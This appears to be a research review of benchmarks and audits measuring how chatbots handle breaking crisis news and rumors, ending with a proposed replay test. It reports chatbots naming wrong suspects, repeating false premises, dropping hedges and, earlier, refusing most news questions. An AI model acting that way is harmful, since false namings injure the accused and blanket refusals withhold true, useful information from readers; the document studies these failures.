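In Incident Streams, which ran from 2018 to 2021, programs sorted tweets from emergencies into 25 types, such as requests for search and rescue, and marked how urgently a response officer needed to see each one. TREC reports that people labeled more than 130,000 tweets by hand to provide the correct answers. The labels covered only type and priority, so a false report of trapped people and a true one could both be correctly placed in the same category. McCreadie and Buntain list other weaknesses: the task used only Twitter, scored the kind of information rather than its content, and ignored repetition.

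CrisisFACTS, which replaced it in 2022, added posts from Reddit and Facebook and online news. Programs wrote a summary for each day of a disaster, meant for emergency managers coming on shift. Buntain, Horne and colleagues (2023), in *CrisisFACTS 2023*, describe the scoring in its second year. They pooled the most important facts from all the teams' summaries, and NIST's assessors labeled them as follows:

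| Label | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | Clearly helps in filling out an official incident report | 1 |
| Redundant | Already appears earlier in the same day's summary | 0.5 |
| Poor | Confusing, badly worded or missing a critical detail | 0 |
| Lagged | Already appeared in a previous day's summary | 0 |

The scores and the formulas for precision and coverage come from *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024). Suppose a program reports two useful facts, two redundant ones and a lagged one. It earns 3 points for five facts, so its precision is 0.6. If the day's pool contains ten facts with a score above zero, the program's coverage is 0.3.

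Old news was common. On the second day after the 2020 explosion in Beirut, assessors marked 103 passages as useful and 137 as redundant. On the third day, they marked 94 as useful and 154, about half of all the passages they labeled, as lagged.

None of the four labels means "false". The assessors judged whether a fact would help an emergency manager, and the facts came from the programs' own output, so a plausible rumor that several programs repeated could have received the highest score. Daily summaries are also poorly suited to studying rumors, which can surge and collapse within hours, as the claim that police had named Tripathi did.

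Eleven teams entered in 2023. The organizers ended the task because they had no experienced team to run it the following year.

### Same-day questions for chatbots

People usually ask chatbots questions, so the newer tests score answers instead of summaries. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the audit that Stanford HAI summarized. Every day from February 9 to 22, 2026, the researchers collected the top stories from six BBC services, in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to turn the stories into multiple-choice questions with five options, for example about which city hosted a round of peace talks. Six chatbots with web search answered the questions, typically within 24 hours of the stories' publication.

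| Chatbot | Same-day questions right | Questions with a false premise right | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Suzgun and colleagues consider the scores in the first column a major advance, since the best systems scored about 60% on a similar test in 2022, but they also call them an upper bound. When they asked one April day's questions both ways, accuracy was 86.9% with answer options and about 71% without them. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, often because they found English pages with different details.

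An answer counted as correct if it matched the BBC article. A BBC Hindi story put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language maritime reports gave 10% to 12%, so a chatbot that relied on those reports was marked wrong. Matching answers to one article is a reasonable way to check whether a chatbot finds a specific fact. It would work badly in the first hours after an attack, when reputable outlets contradict one another and some later correct their stories.

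The test is also a weak measure of whether chatbots keep hedges. Suzgun and colleagues attributed only 23 of the 1,497 errors to a dropped or misapplied qualifier, but the questions asked for concrete details, not how certain anyone was. The question writer sometimes dropped qualifiers itself, turning "more than 34%" in an article into "34%" in the answer options.

The second test used 100 questions, each with a small false detail. One asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article credited its figure, 53%, to a different group, the Center for Progressive Reform. Chatbots could also choose a sixth option, that they had too little information to answer. GPT-5 answered 19% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing.

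People ask questions like this in a crisis because they have already heard a rumor. The X users who asked Grok about Michael Mallinson after Kirk's killing had the wrong name in their question. For such users, the chatbot's noticing the false premise may matter more than its picking the right option. Claude noticed 78% of the false premises but still chose a wrong answer more than half the time. The accuracy column is also hard to interpret, because Suzgun and colleagues define a correct response in one place as rejecting the premise or recovering the true fact, and in another as declining to answer.

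### A rule against changing answers

*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) measures how well models search the web, using a test they could not pass from memory. The researchers started with events listed on Wikipedia's current-events pages and gathered about five news articles on each. GPT-5.1 wrote questions that required combining several of the articles, along with answers, then answered each question again from the same articles. The researchers kept only the questions whose two answers matched. One of them reviewed the remaining questions until 200 had passed, rejecting about 15%. The test questions concerned events in November and December 2025, and models answered them weeks later.

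Without web access, models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of questions correctly, sometimes by intelligent guessing, as when several inferred that the CIA had carried out a strike on a Venezuelan dock. With search, scores ranged from 11% for a small open model to 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 using the company's own search service.

The instructions require the question writer to avoid "facts that are likely to change over time", such as fluctuating statistics and the number of victims of an event. Under this rule, the writer also had to reject a question about aid deliveries under a Gaza ceasefire agreement, partly because the terms might change. The instructions also forbid questions that contrast one report's claims with another's.

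These choices make sense for a test of search skill. If a death toll rises from 4 to 15 in a day, a marker can't grade an answer without knowing when someone asked. But the rules exclude most of what people want to know in the first hours of a crisis, including the casualty figures that TREC's teams tried to follow in 2013. Zhang and colleagues say they did not study changing answers, and they are working on a version that will include them.

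Two other recent tests do vary the time. *LiveFact* (2026) gives a model evidence from before or after an event and has it judge claims, to test whether it recognizes when the evidence is incomplete. Language models wrote the claims and people checked them, so they are not real rumors. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) puts 42 questions to models at 11 successive points in a crisis. The questions concern broad developments that could later be checked, so the test is closer to forecasting than to telling someone what has just happened.

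### Audits by journalists, watchdogs and media researchers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is the largest audit by news organizations. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and rated about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death, and other chatbots later gave similarly outdated answers about Charlie Kirk.

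Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, reported worse results in May 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% had at least one factual error.

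NewsGuard's monthly audits start from false claims instead of news stories. Analysts took ten circulating false claims and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The third tests resistance to misuse and has little to do with ordinary readers.

For *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) at Queensland University of Technology posed as a "casually curious" user and asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in late 2024. Five were old, such as the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job. The other four concerned recent news: that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that the attempt on Donald Trump's life was staged, and that Trump had rigged the 2024 election. The researchers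 chose the recent ones to see how chatbots would respond before many fact-checks existed.

The researchers coded each answer for features such as countering the claim with facts, pointing to reliable sources, or presenting the theory and the evidence as equals, but gave no accuracy score. Chatbots countered the claim in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones, so the wording made little difference. The apparent conflict with the false-premise results may arise because the false premises were small details that a chatbot could easily overlook, while a question about who is controlling a hurricane is easy to recognize as a conspiracy theory.

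A theory's age did not predict the answers well. The Hurricane Milton theory was only weeks old and drew about as much pushback as the 9/11 theory. The two theories about Trump drew less, partly because Gemini refused many political questions. FitzGerald and colleagues think companies have trained their chatbots to resist particular topics, such as racist claims, which would leave the chatbots less prepared for a new rumor on another subject.

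### Why the figures differ

These studies' results range from 95% of answers correct to 90% failing, and much of the difference comes from what counts as a failure. In Forum AI's study, the failure rate for election answers rises from 36% to 90% when bias and sourcing count as well as factual errors. In the broadcasters' study, the failure rate rises from 20% to 45%. Different criteria also help explain why Gemini models ranked near the top in Suzgun and colleagues' study, which scored only correctness, and at the bottom in the broadcasters' study, which also checked sources. The two studies tested different versions, so some of the difference may be real improvement.

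In NewsGuard's audit, whether chatbots got better or worse depends on whether refusals count as failures. Chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate improved from 49% to 35%. In a crisis, "nobody knows yet" is often the best answer available, and a scoring rule that treats it as a failure would favor systems that guess.

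Scores also depend on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the LiveNewsBench questions correctly with the search tools Zhang and colleagues built, and 40% with the search service its developer, Anthropic, provides. A score for "Claude" may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of the product a particular reader uses.

The remaining difference comes from the questions and who chose them. Suzgun and colleagues used stories from a large, well-indexed news organization, which favors chatbots, and acknowledge that less prominent outlets would probably be harder. Gemini 3 Flash wrote their questions and also scored highest, so its lead of less than a point over Grok means little. NewsGuard chooses claims that it already knows to be false, and Full Fact likewise tested chatbots on claims it was about to debunk. Broadcasters decided which faults to count in their ratings,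 and they compete with AI assistants for readers and disagree with AI companies over the use of their journalism, though that doesn't make their ratings wrong. Renault and colleagues and Wack and Warren instead started from questions that people had put to Grok.

| Test | What it asks for | When | What counts as correct | Who chose the events or questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Summarization | Sentences about an unfolding event | Throughout a replayed event | A fact from Wikipedia's edits, early and not repeated | TREC organizers |
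| Incident Streams | The type and priority of each tweet | After the event | The label that people gave the tweet | TREC organizers |
| CrisisFACTS | A daily disaster summary | Once for each day of a replayed event | A fact that assessors find useful and new | TREC organizers |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Details from BBC stories | Usually within 24 hours | The detail in the BBC article | Gemini 3 Flash, from BBC stories |
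| Zhang and colleagues | Facts combined from several articles | Weeks after the event | A stable answer drawn from the articles | GPT-5.1, from events on Wikipedia |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC | Answers to news questions | Once, in mid-2025 | No significant problem in a journalist's judgment | Public broadcasters |
| Forum AI | Answers about politics, health and world affairs | Once, by May 2026 | No failure on accuracy, bias or sources | Forum AI |
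| NewsGuard | Responses to false claims | Monthly, while the claims circulate | The chatbot debunks the claim | NewsGuard's analysts |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Answers about conspiracy theories | Once, in late 2024 | No single score; ten features of the answer | The researchers |

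## Which findings about crowds hold for AI news systems

Few of the chatbot tests cover the first hours after an attack, when most rumors form. Research on crowds covers those hours in detail, but chatbots may not behave as Twitter users did, because a language model has no followers, no fear for its own safety and no reputation to protect.

It is reasonable to apply a finding about crowds to an AI news system if whatever caused it in the crowd is also present in the system. For example, most retweets come soon after the original tweet, presumably because newer posts push older ones out of sight. A chatbot has no feed, so that pattern doesn't help predict how long people will keep receiving a wrong answer. By contrast, ten newspapers that print the same wire story provide only one reporter's evidence, whether a person or a program reads them.

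The rule only suggests which findings might hold for AI systems. Researchers inferred many of the causes from a few events, and a system could share a cause without showing the effect. Judging whether a finding holds therefore also requires evidence from AI systems, and a finding without such evidence counts as untested.

| Finding about crowds | Likely cause | Verdict for AI news systems |
|---|---|---|
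| Rumors fill gaps in information | People want an answer before anyone can verify one | Holds in changed form |
| Repetition is weak evidence of truth | Many reports copy one source | Holds |
| Corrections come late and reach fewer people | Checking takes time, and people share corrections less than claims | Lateness holds; reach is untested |
| Official confirmation ends many rumors | People trust the authority and wait for its answer | Holds in changed form |
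| Early doubt is a useful signal | People put their uncertainty into words | Fails for the wording of answers; untested for incoming posts |
| Users contradict one another in public | Everyone can see the same post and reply to it | Fails for private answers |
| Many rumors are true, so silence has a cost | Early reports often come from people who saw something | Holds |

### Gaps in information

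Shibutani thought rumors form when people need news and the usual channels don't supply it. Missing facts affect an AI news system as much as a crowd, since the system can't retrieve what nobody has published. The need for news affects them differently, because a person following an attack can wait without posting anything, while a chatbot receives a direct question and nearly always answers it.

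In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how readily language models decline to answer. They gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or organization, with nothing to show which table was right, and included "Can't be answered" among the possible answers. Seven models gave that answer a probability below 3%, and only one gave it more than 50%. The chatbots most people use today are more capable than these models and may decline more sensibly.

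Models also fill gaps between true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on rumors from six real events, including the Sydney siege. Twelve of the models accepted the rumors in more than 65% of trials, although the posts they were shown did not establish those rumors. The researchers chose the posts to mislead, so the rate for ordinary posts is probably lower.

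According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard described chatbots "stumbling into data voids where only the malign actors offer information". False information can also fill these voids by mistake, which seems to be how Channel3Now came to publish the false name for the Southport attacker.

Rumors do fill gaps in AI answers, but the pressure to fill them comes from how companies build the product. The information can also be missing only from the system, as when ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture while news sites were reporting it. A system should therefore search whenever a question could concern a recent event, especially a surprising one. When it finds little, that should be part of the answer. After an attack like the one in Southport, a system is more likely to find that the police have named nobody if it retrieves their latest statement than if it searches for the attacker's name.

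### Repetition

Suppose that, before any report names him, there is a 1% chance that a certain man carried out an attack. A report naming him is three times likelier to appear if he did it than if he didn't. A 1% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and each independent report multiplies the odds by three:

odds after n independent reports = (1/99) × 3ⁿ

Ten independent reports multiply the odds of the man's guilt by 59,049, which makes the probability 99.8%. If the ten reports are copies of one report, they count only once, so the odds are 3 to 99 and the probability is 2.9%. The headlines could look identical in both cases. It takes five independent reports to make his guilt more likely than not.

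Real reports are often neither fully independent nor exact copies, because a newspaper may phone the police before it reprints a story. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much evidence such partly dependent reports provide. In its setup, each report is right 65% of the time, and a source sends out three reports that agree. These count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if they are exact copies.

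Copying is common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of them. That is a minimum, because their sample left out most of the full collection. In a labeled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 came from a news agency, 40 from papers with the same owner and 22 from other licensed content. Another 27 were false matches, mostly caused by text such as login notices.

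Metales and colleagues then tested whether models treat copies as extra evidence. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed them to invented outlets and asked four models whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reprints | Three reprints, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
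| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted three copies much more often than one report, and the note did not help. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but then also rejected every true claim, so the note seems to have acted as a warning. The model accepted all 80 false claims when the three reports were worded differently. All four models are older than those behind today's leading chatbots, so the exact rates may be out of date.

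Shao and colleagues told newer models to count each source once, and the results suggest that this simple instruction won't solve the problem. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their estimates became less accurate because they discarded real evidence. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction did harm when the reports were independent and helped when they were copies. A model can benefit from the instruction only if something tells it which reports are copies.

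This finding holds for AI systems, and the remedy is to group the copies before the model reads them. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping retrieved records by claim, so that extra copies add no weight whichever model writes the answer. Metales and colleagues tested a similar method on 15,084 real articles with false claims inserted, showing the model one report from each group of copies. The share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted fell from about 60% to 9%, while the share of true ones it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points.

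Copies are hard to detect once they have been reworded. Software that compared wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of 200 articles that an AI model had rewritten. Comparing the names, numbers and quotations in two articles caught 91% of those rewrites but only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had reworked the same material, because journalists usually add details of their own. A rule that accepts any claim with two apparently independent sources is therefore risky. If the software catches 92% of copies, it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten copies, and a missed copy will look like a second source.

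### Late corrections

In crowds, corrections come late because somebody has to notice the rumor, check it and often get permission to post. A chatbot needs no permission, but it has to wait for someone to publish a correction and then find that correction. Full Fact's test suggests that finding it is an obstacle. Chatbots also depend heavily on search for ordinary news. When Suzgun and colleagues turned web search off, the chatbots' accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%, and some of the remaining correct answers were probably guesses, since the questions were multiple choice with five options.

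On Twitter, a correction spreads only if users share it, and they share corrections less than claims. A chatbot can give the corrected answer to everyone who asks afterward, but someone who received a false name at 8 p.m. learns of the correction only by asking again. Whether corrected answers reach more people than corrective tweets depends on how many people ask early and never return, which none of these studies measured.

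A chatbot company often has a record of who received the wrong answer, which Twitter users never had. It could add a dated correction to the earlier conversation and notify the user. People would soon ignore notifications if they got one for every change in a death toll, so the company should reserve them for false accusations and safety information. Search summaries can't be corrected this way because they have no conversation to return to. Every answer about a developing event should also show when it was written, since even accurate answers can become outdated, as old tweets did during the Dutch broadcaster siege.

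### Official confirmation

An official statement can end a rumor when people trust the official and are waiting for one answer. Language models don't wait for an answer, but they do give official sources more weight. Schuster and colleagues added a source to each of their conflicting tables and measured how the models' choices changed. The models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. The agencies were fictional, so the models were responding to the kind of source, not to an agency's record.

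A little repetition reversed this preference. When two social media accounts each supplied a table with the same information, all 13 models favored it over the government's. They did the same when one account's table appeared twice. When the researchers listed both accounts above a single table, the models mostly stayed with the government. The repeated text seems to have mattered more than the number of sources. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. After police deny a rumor, a news system might retrieve one police statement and a dozen posts repeating the rumor, and it could favor the posts.

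The label "police" is also easy to fake, as Channel3Now's post about Southport shows. Asking the model to check may not be enough. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) found that models often adopted outside answers that they had correctly judged to be wrong when asked separately. On logic problems, the models did so 93% to 100% of the time. A news question is a different task, but the result is a good reason for separate software to look for a statement attributed to police on the force's own website or account, and remove the attribution if the statement isn't there.

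Official confirmation works on AI systems, though not quite as it does on crowds, because models favor officials but repeated copies of a claim or a false source label can mislead them. Officials also make mistakes, as they did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and are usually most reliable about their own operations. A system should keep the attribution and the time, for example "Merseyside Police said at noon that the name was wrong", instead of turning the statement into a plain fact. If the police later change their account, readers can see which version they were given.

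### Early doubt

A retweet repeats the original post word for word, including any doubt it expresses, but an AI summary is new text, so it conveys that doubt only if the model restates it.

Models often change how certain a scientific finding sounds when they rewrite it as news. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings as if for The New York Times. Another model then judged whether each rewrite expressed more or less certainty than the original. The main test covered five models, and between 44% and 75% of each model's rewrites changed the certainty. News stories that people had written about the same findings changed it in 24% of cases, although those writers may have had more information to work with.

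Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 lowered it in about two thirds of the cases it changed. Larger models still made many changes, from 46% for GPT-5.4 to 70% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The measurements are rough because the people who checked the judging model's work often disagreed about which sentence sounded more certain.

Instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the level of certainty, the average share of altered news rewrites fell from 64% to 42%. The models now raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the bias mostly disappeared, but many individual sentences were still wrong. Repeated rewriting can add to the errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one rewrite and 40% after five. With the scientific findings,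 most of the change came in the first rewrite. A chatbot that summarizes an AI summary could therefore remove more of the original's doubt, though nobody tested this on news.

Models also often leave out whose claim they are reporting. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked three AI tools questions about the legal fight over TikTok, using up to 300 documents, and found unsupported statements in 12 of 40 answers. Few were invented names or numbers. More often, a tool presented one person's opinion as general fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers. Because one person labeled all the answers, the count is less useful than the kind of error.

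Summaries may be especially likely to drop informal expressions of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which used Japanese YouTube videos, found that summarizing removed conversational hedges more than formal ones. If this also happens with posts in other languages, a summary would be more likely to drop the doubt in "not sure but I think I heard shots" than in "police have not confirmed". *SciZoom* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23% less common in machine learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, but authors may have changed their habits for other reasons.

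*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026), by contrast, checked 41,331 summaries of single news articles and found that the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's facts on average. But these were ordinary articles, and none of the studies measured how often summaries drop hedges in the first hours of a crisis, when hedges make up far more of the text.

Readers can't treat a confident AI answer as a sign that somebody has established the claim, so in this sense the finding about early doubt does not hold for AI news systems. The BBC/EBU toolkit on AI news answers rightly lists an over-confident tone as a fault. Doubt in incoming posts could still help software spot rumors early, as Starbird and colleagues suggested, but that remains untested for AI news systems.

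One solution is to store each claim's status separately from its wording, including who made the claim, when, and whether anyone has confirmed or denied it. The software could then print that status beside the claim, whatever the model wrote. Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting it if the certainty has changed.

*LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) describes a system that keeps uncertainty in disaster reports. It applies a language model to more than 200,000 tweets about six earthquakes. The model is given US Geological Survey estimates of shaking and damage, then rates each claim's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The system sorts the tweets into four groups by these scores and writes separate reports, so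 an emergency manager can see which claims fit the estimates and which need checking.

The scores measure plausibility, so a true report of a collapsed building in an area of light shaking could get a low score. Douglas and colleagues tested whether the scores varied and whether the reports differed, not whether the plausible claims were true. The method also needs independent measurements, which exist for earthquakes, but nothing comparable could rate the plausibility of a suspect's name.

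### Public contradiction

On Twitter, anyone who saw a false post could reply to it, and other readers could see the reply. Only the user sees a private chatbot answer, so no one else can correct it, and two people who get conflicting answers may never find out.

Losing the replies may matter less than it seems, since most denials of the Lakemba and WestJet rumors repeated what a journalist or an official had written. The bigger loss is that people who know the truth can't see the error. A WestJet employee noticed the hijacking rumor at home because it was on Twitter. If it had spread only through private chats, the airline might not have heard about it until a worried relative called.

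One repair to a central system can fix every later answer. Nobody could edit the thousands of tweets that named Tripathi, but a company can remove a fake page from its index, and no later user will get an answer based on it. Until the company finds out about the page, though, the system may repeat the error to everyone who asks. Grok falls somewhere between a crowd and a central system, because users could see its answers about "Edward Crabtree" and correct them, though the answers improved slowly.

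Public contradiction therefore doesn't work for private answers, and works only partly for assistants that reply in public threads. When an airline or a police force can settle the question, the ease of updating an AI system probably makes up for this loss, provided the company hears about errors quickly. Updating is a poorer substitute in disputes over elections or wars, where the company itself would have to decide who is right.

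Companies could restore some of the public check by publishing a dated list of false crisis answers they have corrected. They also need someone on duty at all hours to take error reports from police forces and falsely accused people. Answers can also show when sources disagree. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) proposes displaying, next to the verdict on a claim, how far different sources agree. In a crisis, this could be as simple as "Two websites name a suspect. The police have not."

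### The cost of silence

AI news systems read the same kinds of early reports as crowds do, and many of those reports prove true. A system that refuses to discuss anything unconfirmed will also withhold the true ones. Its users may then turn to search engines, which did worse than chatbots in the propaganda test that Huo reported.

In 2024, companies trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). As chatbots stopped refusing, they both repeated and debunked more false claims, which NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) calls a "structural tradeoff". But NewsGuard's audit tested only false claims, so it could not measure the benefit of confirming true ones and makes answering look worse than it is.

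Strict rules have a similar drawback. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, a rule that accepted only claims with two separate sources let through 80% of true claims when a fifth of them had a single source, but only 22% when four fifths did. In the first hour of a disaster, the share of true claims with a single source is likely to be closer to four fifths.

This finding holds for AI news systems. "Unconfirmed" should be an ordinary answer, given along with who is making the claim and what would settle it. How readily a system should pass on such a claim depends on what readers can do with it. If people on the Chilean coast report a tsunami and there is only a 10% chance that they are right, the system should still tell others nearby, because walking uphill takes little effort and staying could be fatal.

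### Unconfirmed names

A suspect's name is different because most readers can do nothing useful with it, while the person named may suffer within minutes, as the Tripathi family did. This is the main argument for withholding names until the police or a court releases them. A label such as "unconfirmed" offers weak protection because models and people often drop hedges, and a user can post a screenshot that cuts it off. Readers may also take a chatbot's mention of a name as confirmation.

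The argument for reporting a name along with its status is that many users have already seen the name. Someone who asks whether Ali Al-Shakati attacked the children in Southport learns nothing from a refusal and may suspect a cover-up. A refusal can also hurt the accused. If the FBI had published its doubts that Sunil Tripathi was the suspect, a system that refused to discuss names could not have passed those doubts on.

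The two sides disagree partly about facts that experiments could settle, such as whether readers remember that a name was unconfirmed and whether a refusal makes them more suspicious. Until those experiments are done, a sensible policy depends on who brings up the name. A system should not introduce the name of a private person whom no responsible authority has identified, even if many websites print it, because they may all be copying one mistake. If a user supplies a name, the system should answer that the police have not identified anyone, without repeating details of the accusation. Once the police say the name is wrong, the system should report that plainly.

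A chatbot also needs to give the same answer about every name that officials have not addressed. Suppose that on the evening of the Southport attack, a chatbot had called wrong names false but refused to discuss the real one, which the press could not legally print. A user could have identified the boy by trying names until the chatbot refused to answer.

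## What a test based on rumor research would measure

A replay test, which feeds a system the reports of an event in order, could show whether a chatbot handles unconfirmed names this way. It would need to penalize false statements, which TREC's replay test for summaries did not do. It could also use findings from rumor research on when claims appear, how long they take to be confirmed or disproved, and how many prove true.

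### Building the test

The organizers first have to choose more than one event. Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018), in *All-in-one*, published the full PHEME rumor dataset with a label for every rumor thread. Among the threads resolved as true or false, 82% were true in both the Sydney siege and the Ottawa shooting, but only 46% were true in the Germanwings crash. In the Ferguson protests, 266 of 284 threads were never resolved. A test built on Sydney alone would favor a system that accepts every claim.

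Next, the organizers collect the posts, news alerts, articles and police statements about each event, with the time of each. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) calls search engines unreliable for finding past news and instead uses CommonCrawl News, a free archive of monthly snapshots with accurate dates. Later information can slip in easily. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a page whose text contained nothing from after the cutoff but whose link title mentioned a later date. It is hard to tell whether such a date reveals later information, because it may refer to a scheduled event.

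Journalists then write a record of what sources had published by each moment. For every claim, they list who made it, when, and whether anyone had confirmed or denied it. PHEME's labels don't supply this, because they show only how each story ended. For the morning of April 19, 2013, part of the record for the Boston bombing might look like this:

| Time | What sources had published | Good answer to "Who are the suspects?" | Bad answer |
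|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 a.m. | FBI photos without names; guesses online about Sunil Tripathi | The FBI has released photos but no names | Sunil Tripathi |
| 3:00 a.m. | Tweets saying the police scanner had named Tripathi | The police have not named anyone | Police have identified Sunil Tripathi |
| 5:30 a.m. | An NBC report that Tripathi was not a suspect | The authorities have not released any names | Sunil Tripathi |
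| 7:00 a.m. | The FBI's naming of the Tsarnaev brothers | Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev | The police have not named anyone |

The organizers score each answer against the record as it stood when the system gave the answer, so "the police have not named anyone" is right at 3 a.m. and wrong at 7 a.m. A system that named the Tsarnaevs at 3 a.m. would also fail, even though the name is correct, because nothing it had received by then supported that answer.

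The test should include neutral questions, questions that already contain a false name, and questions about true reports. Each should start a new conversation, and the organizers should repeat it several times because chatbots' answers vary. The timing of the questions also matters. Rumor detectors are often tested at fixed times, and *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) uses 1, 6, 12, 24 and 36 hours. The claim about the Boston police scanner spread and collapsed within about four hours, so only one of those checks would fall in that period. *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026) reports that among PHEME's true and false rumors with at least 15 replies, the median time to the fifteenth reply was 28.8 minutes.

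A test could question a system every ten minutes for the first four hours after a claim appears and then hourly until 24 hours have passed, since the median false rumor in PHEME took over 14 hours to settle. With 44 checks, ten claims, six questions and five repeats, a system would give 13,200 answers, about as many as the 12,600 that Suzgun and colleagues collected from six chatbots.

### Five measures

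**False namings** are answers that present the wrong person as responsible before official confirmation. The organizers count them and divide by all answers from that period. They should separate answers where the system introduced the name from those where the user did. They should also report correct names given too early, because in a case like Southport the press could not legally print the real name.

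**Time until a corrected answer** runs from when a correction enters the record to the first check at which the system answers correctly and keeps doing so in later checks. If a chatbot still named Tripathi at 5:30 a.m. but not at 5:40 or later, it took between 14 and 24 minutes to catch up with NBC's 5:16 report. One right answer isn't enough, since Grok went on naming "Edward Crabtree" in some conversations after it had corrected itself in others. The organizers also need to separate errors from facts that changed. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a method for handling documents that disagree, sorts conflicts into changes over time, probable errors in one document, and cases with too little evidence to tell. A death toll that rises from 4 to 15 is usually a change over time, while a false name is an error.

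For every claim that the record lists as unconfirmed, the organizers check whether the answer identifies it as unconfirmed and names who made it. This is easier to score than overall tone. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their AI judge matched the group's average view better than a typical individual did, so it could serve as a second check. They ran it on each pair twice, once in each order, because a model's judgment can depend on which text comes first.

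Doubt in the sources should also affect how likely a system considers a claim. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models new information either as something they had "learned" or as something "someone said", and compared their probability estimates before and after. The information moved the estimates by 16 to 29 points on average in the expected direction. The "someone said" wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 setups. Jhang had no standard for how large the reduction should be, but a few points seems small for an anonymous report in the first hour after an attack.

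**Wrongful dismissal** is the share of answers about true reports that call the report false, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture. "Unconfirmed" doesn't count as a dismissal while the record lists the claim as unconfirmed. A system could avoid both false namings and dismissals by never answering, so the organizers need a measure that penalizes this. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, which is zero for a system that always answers or always declines.

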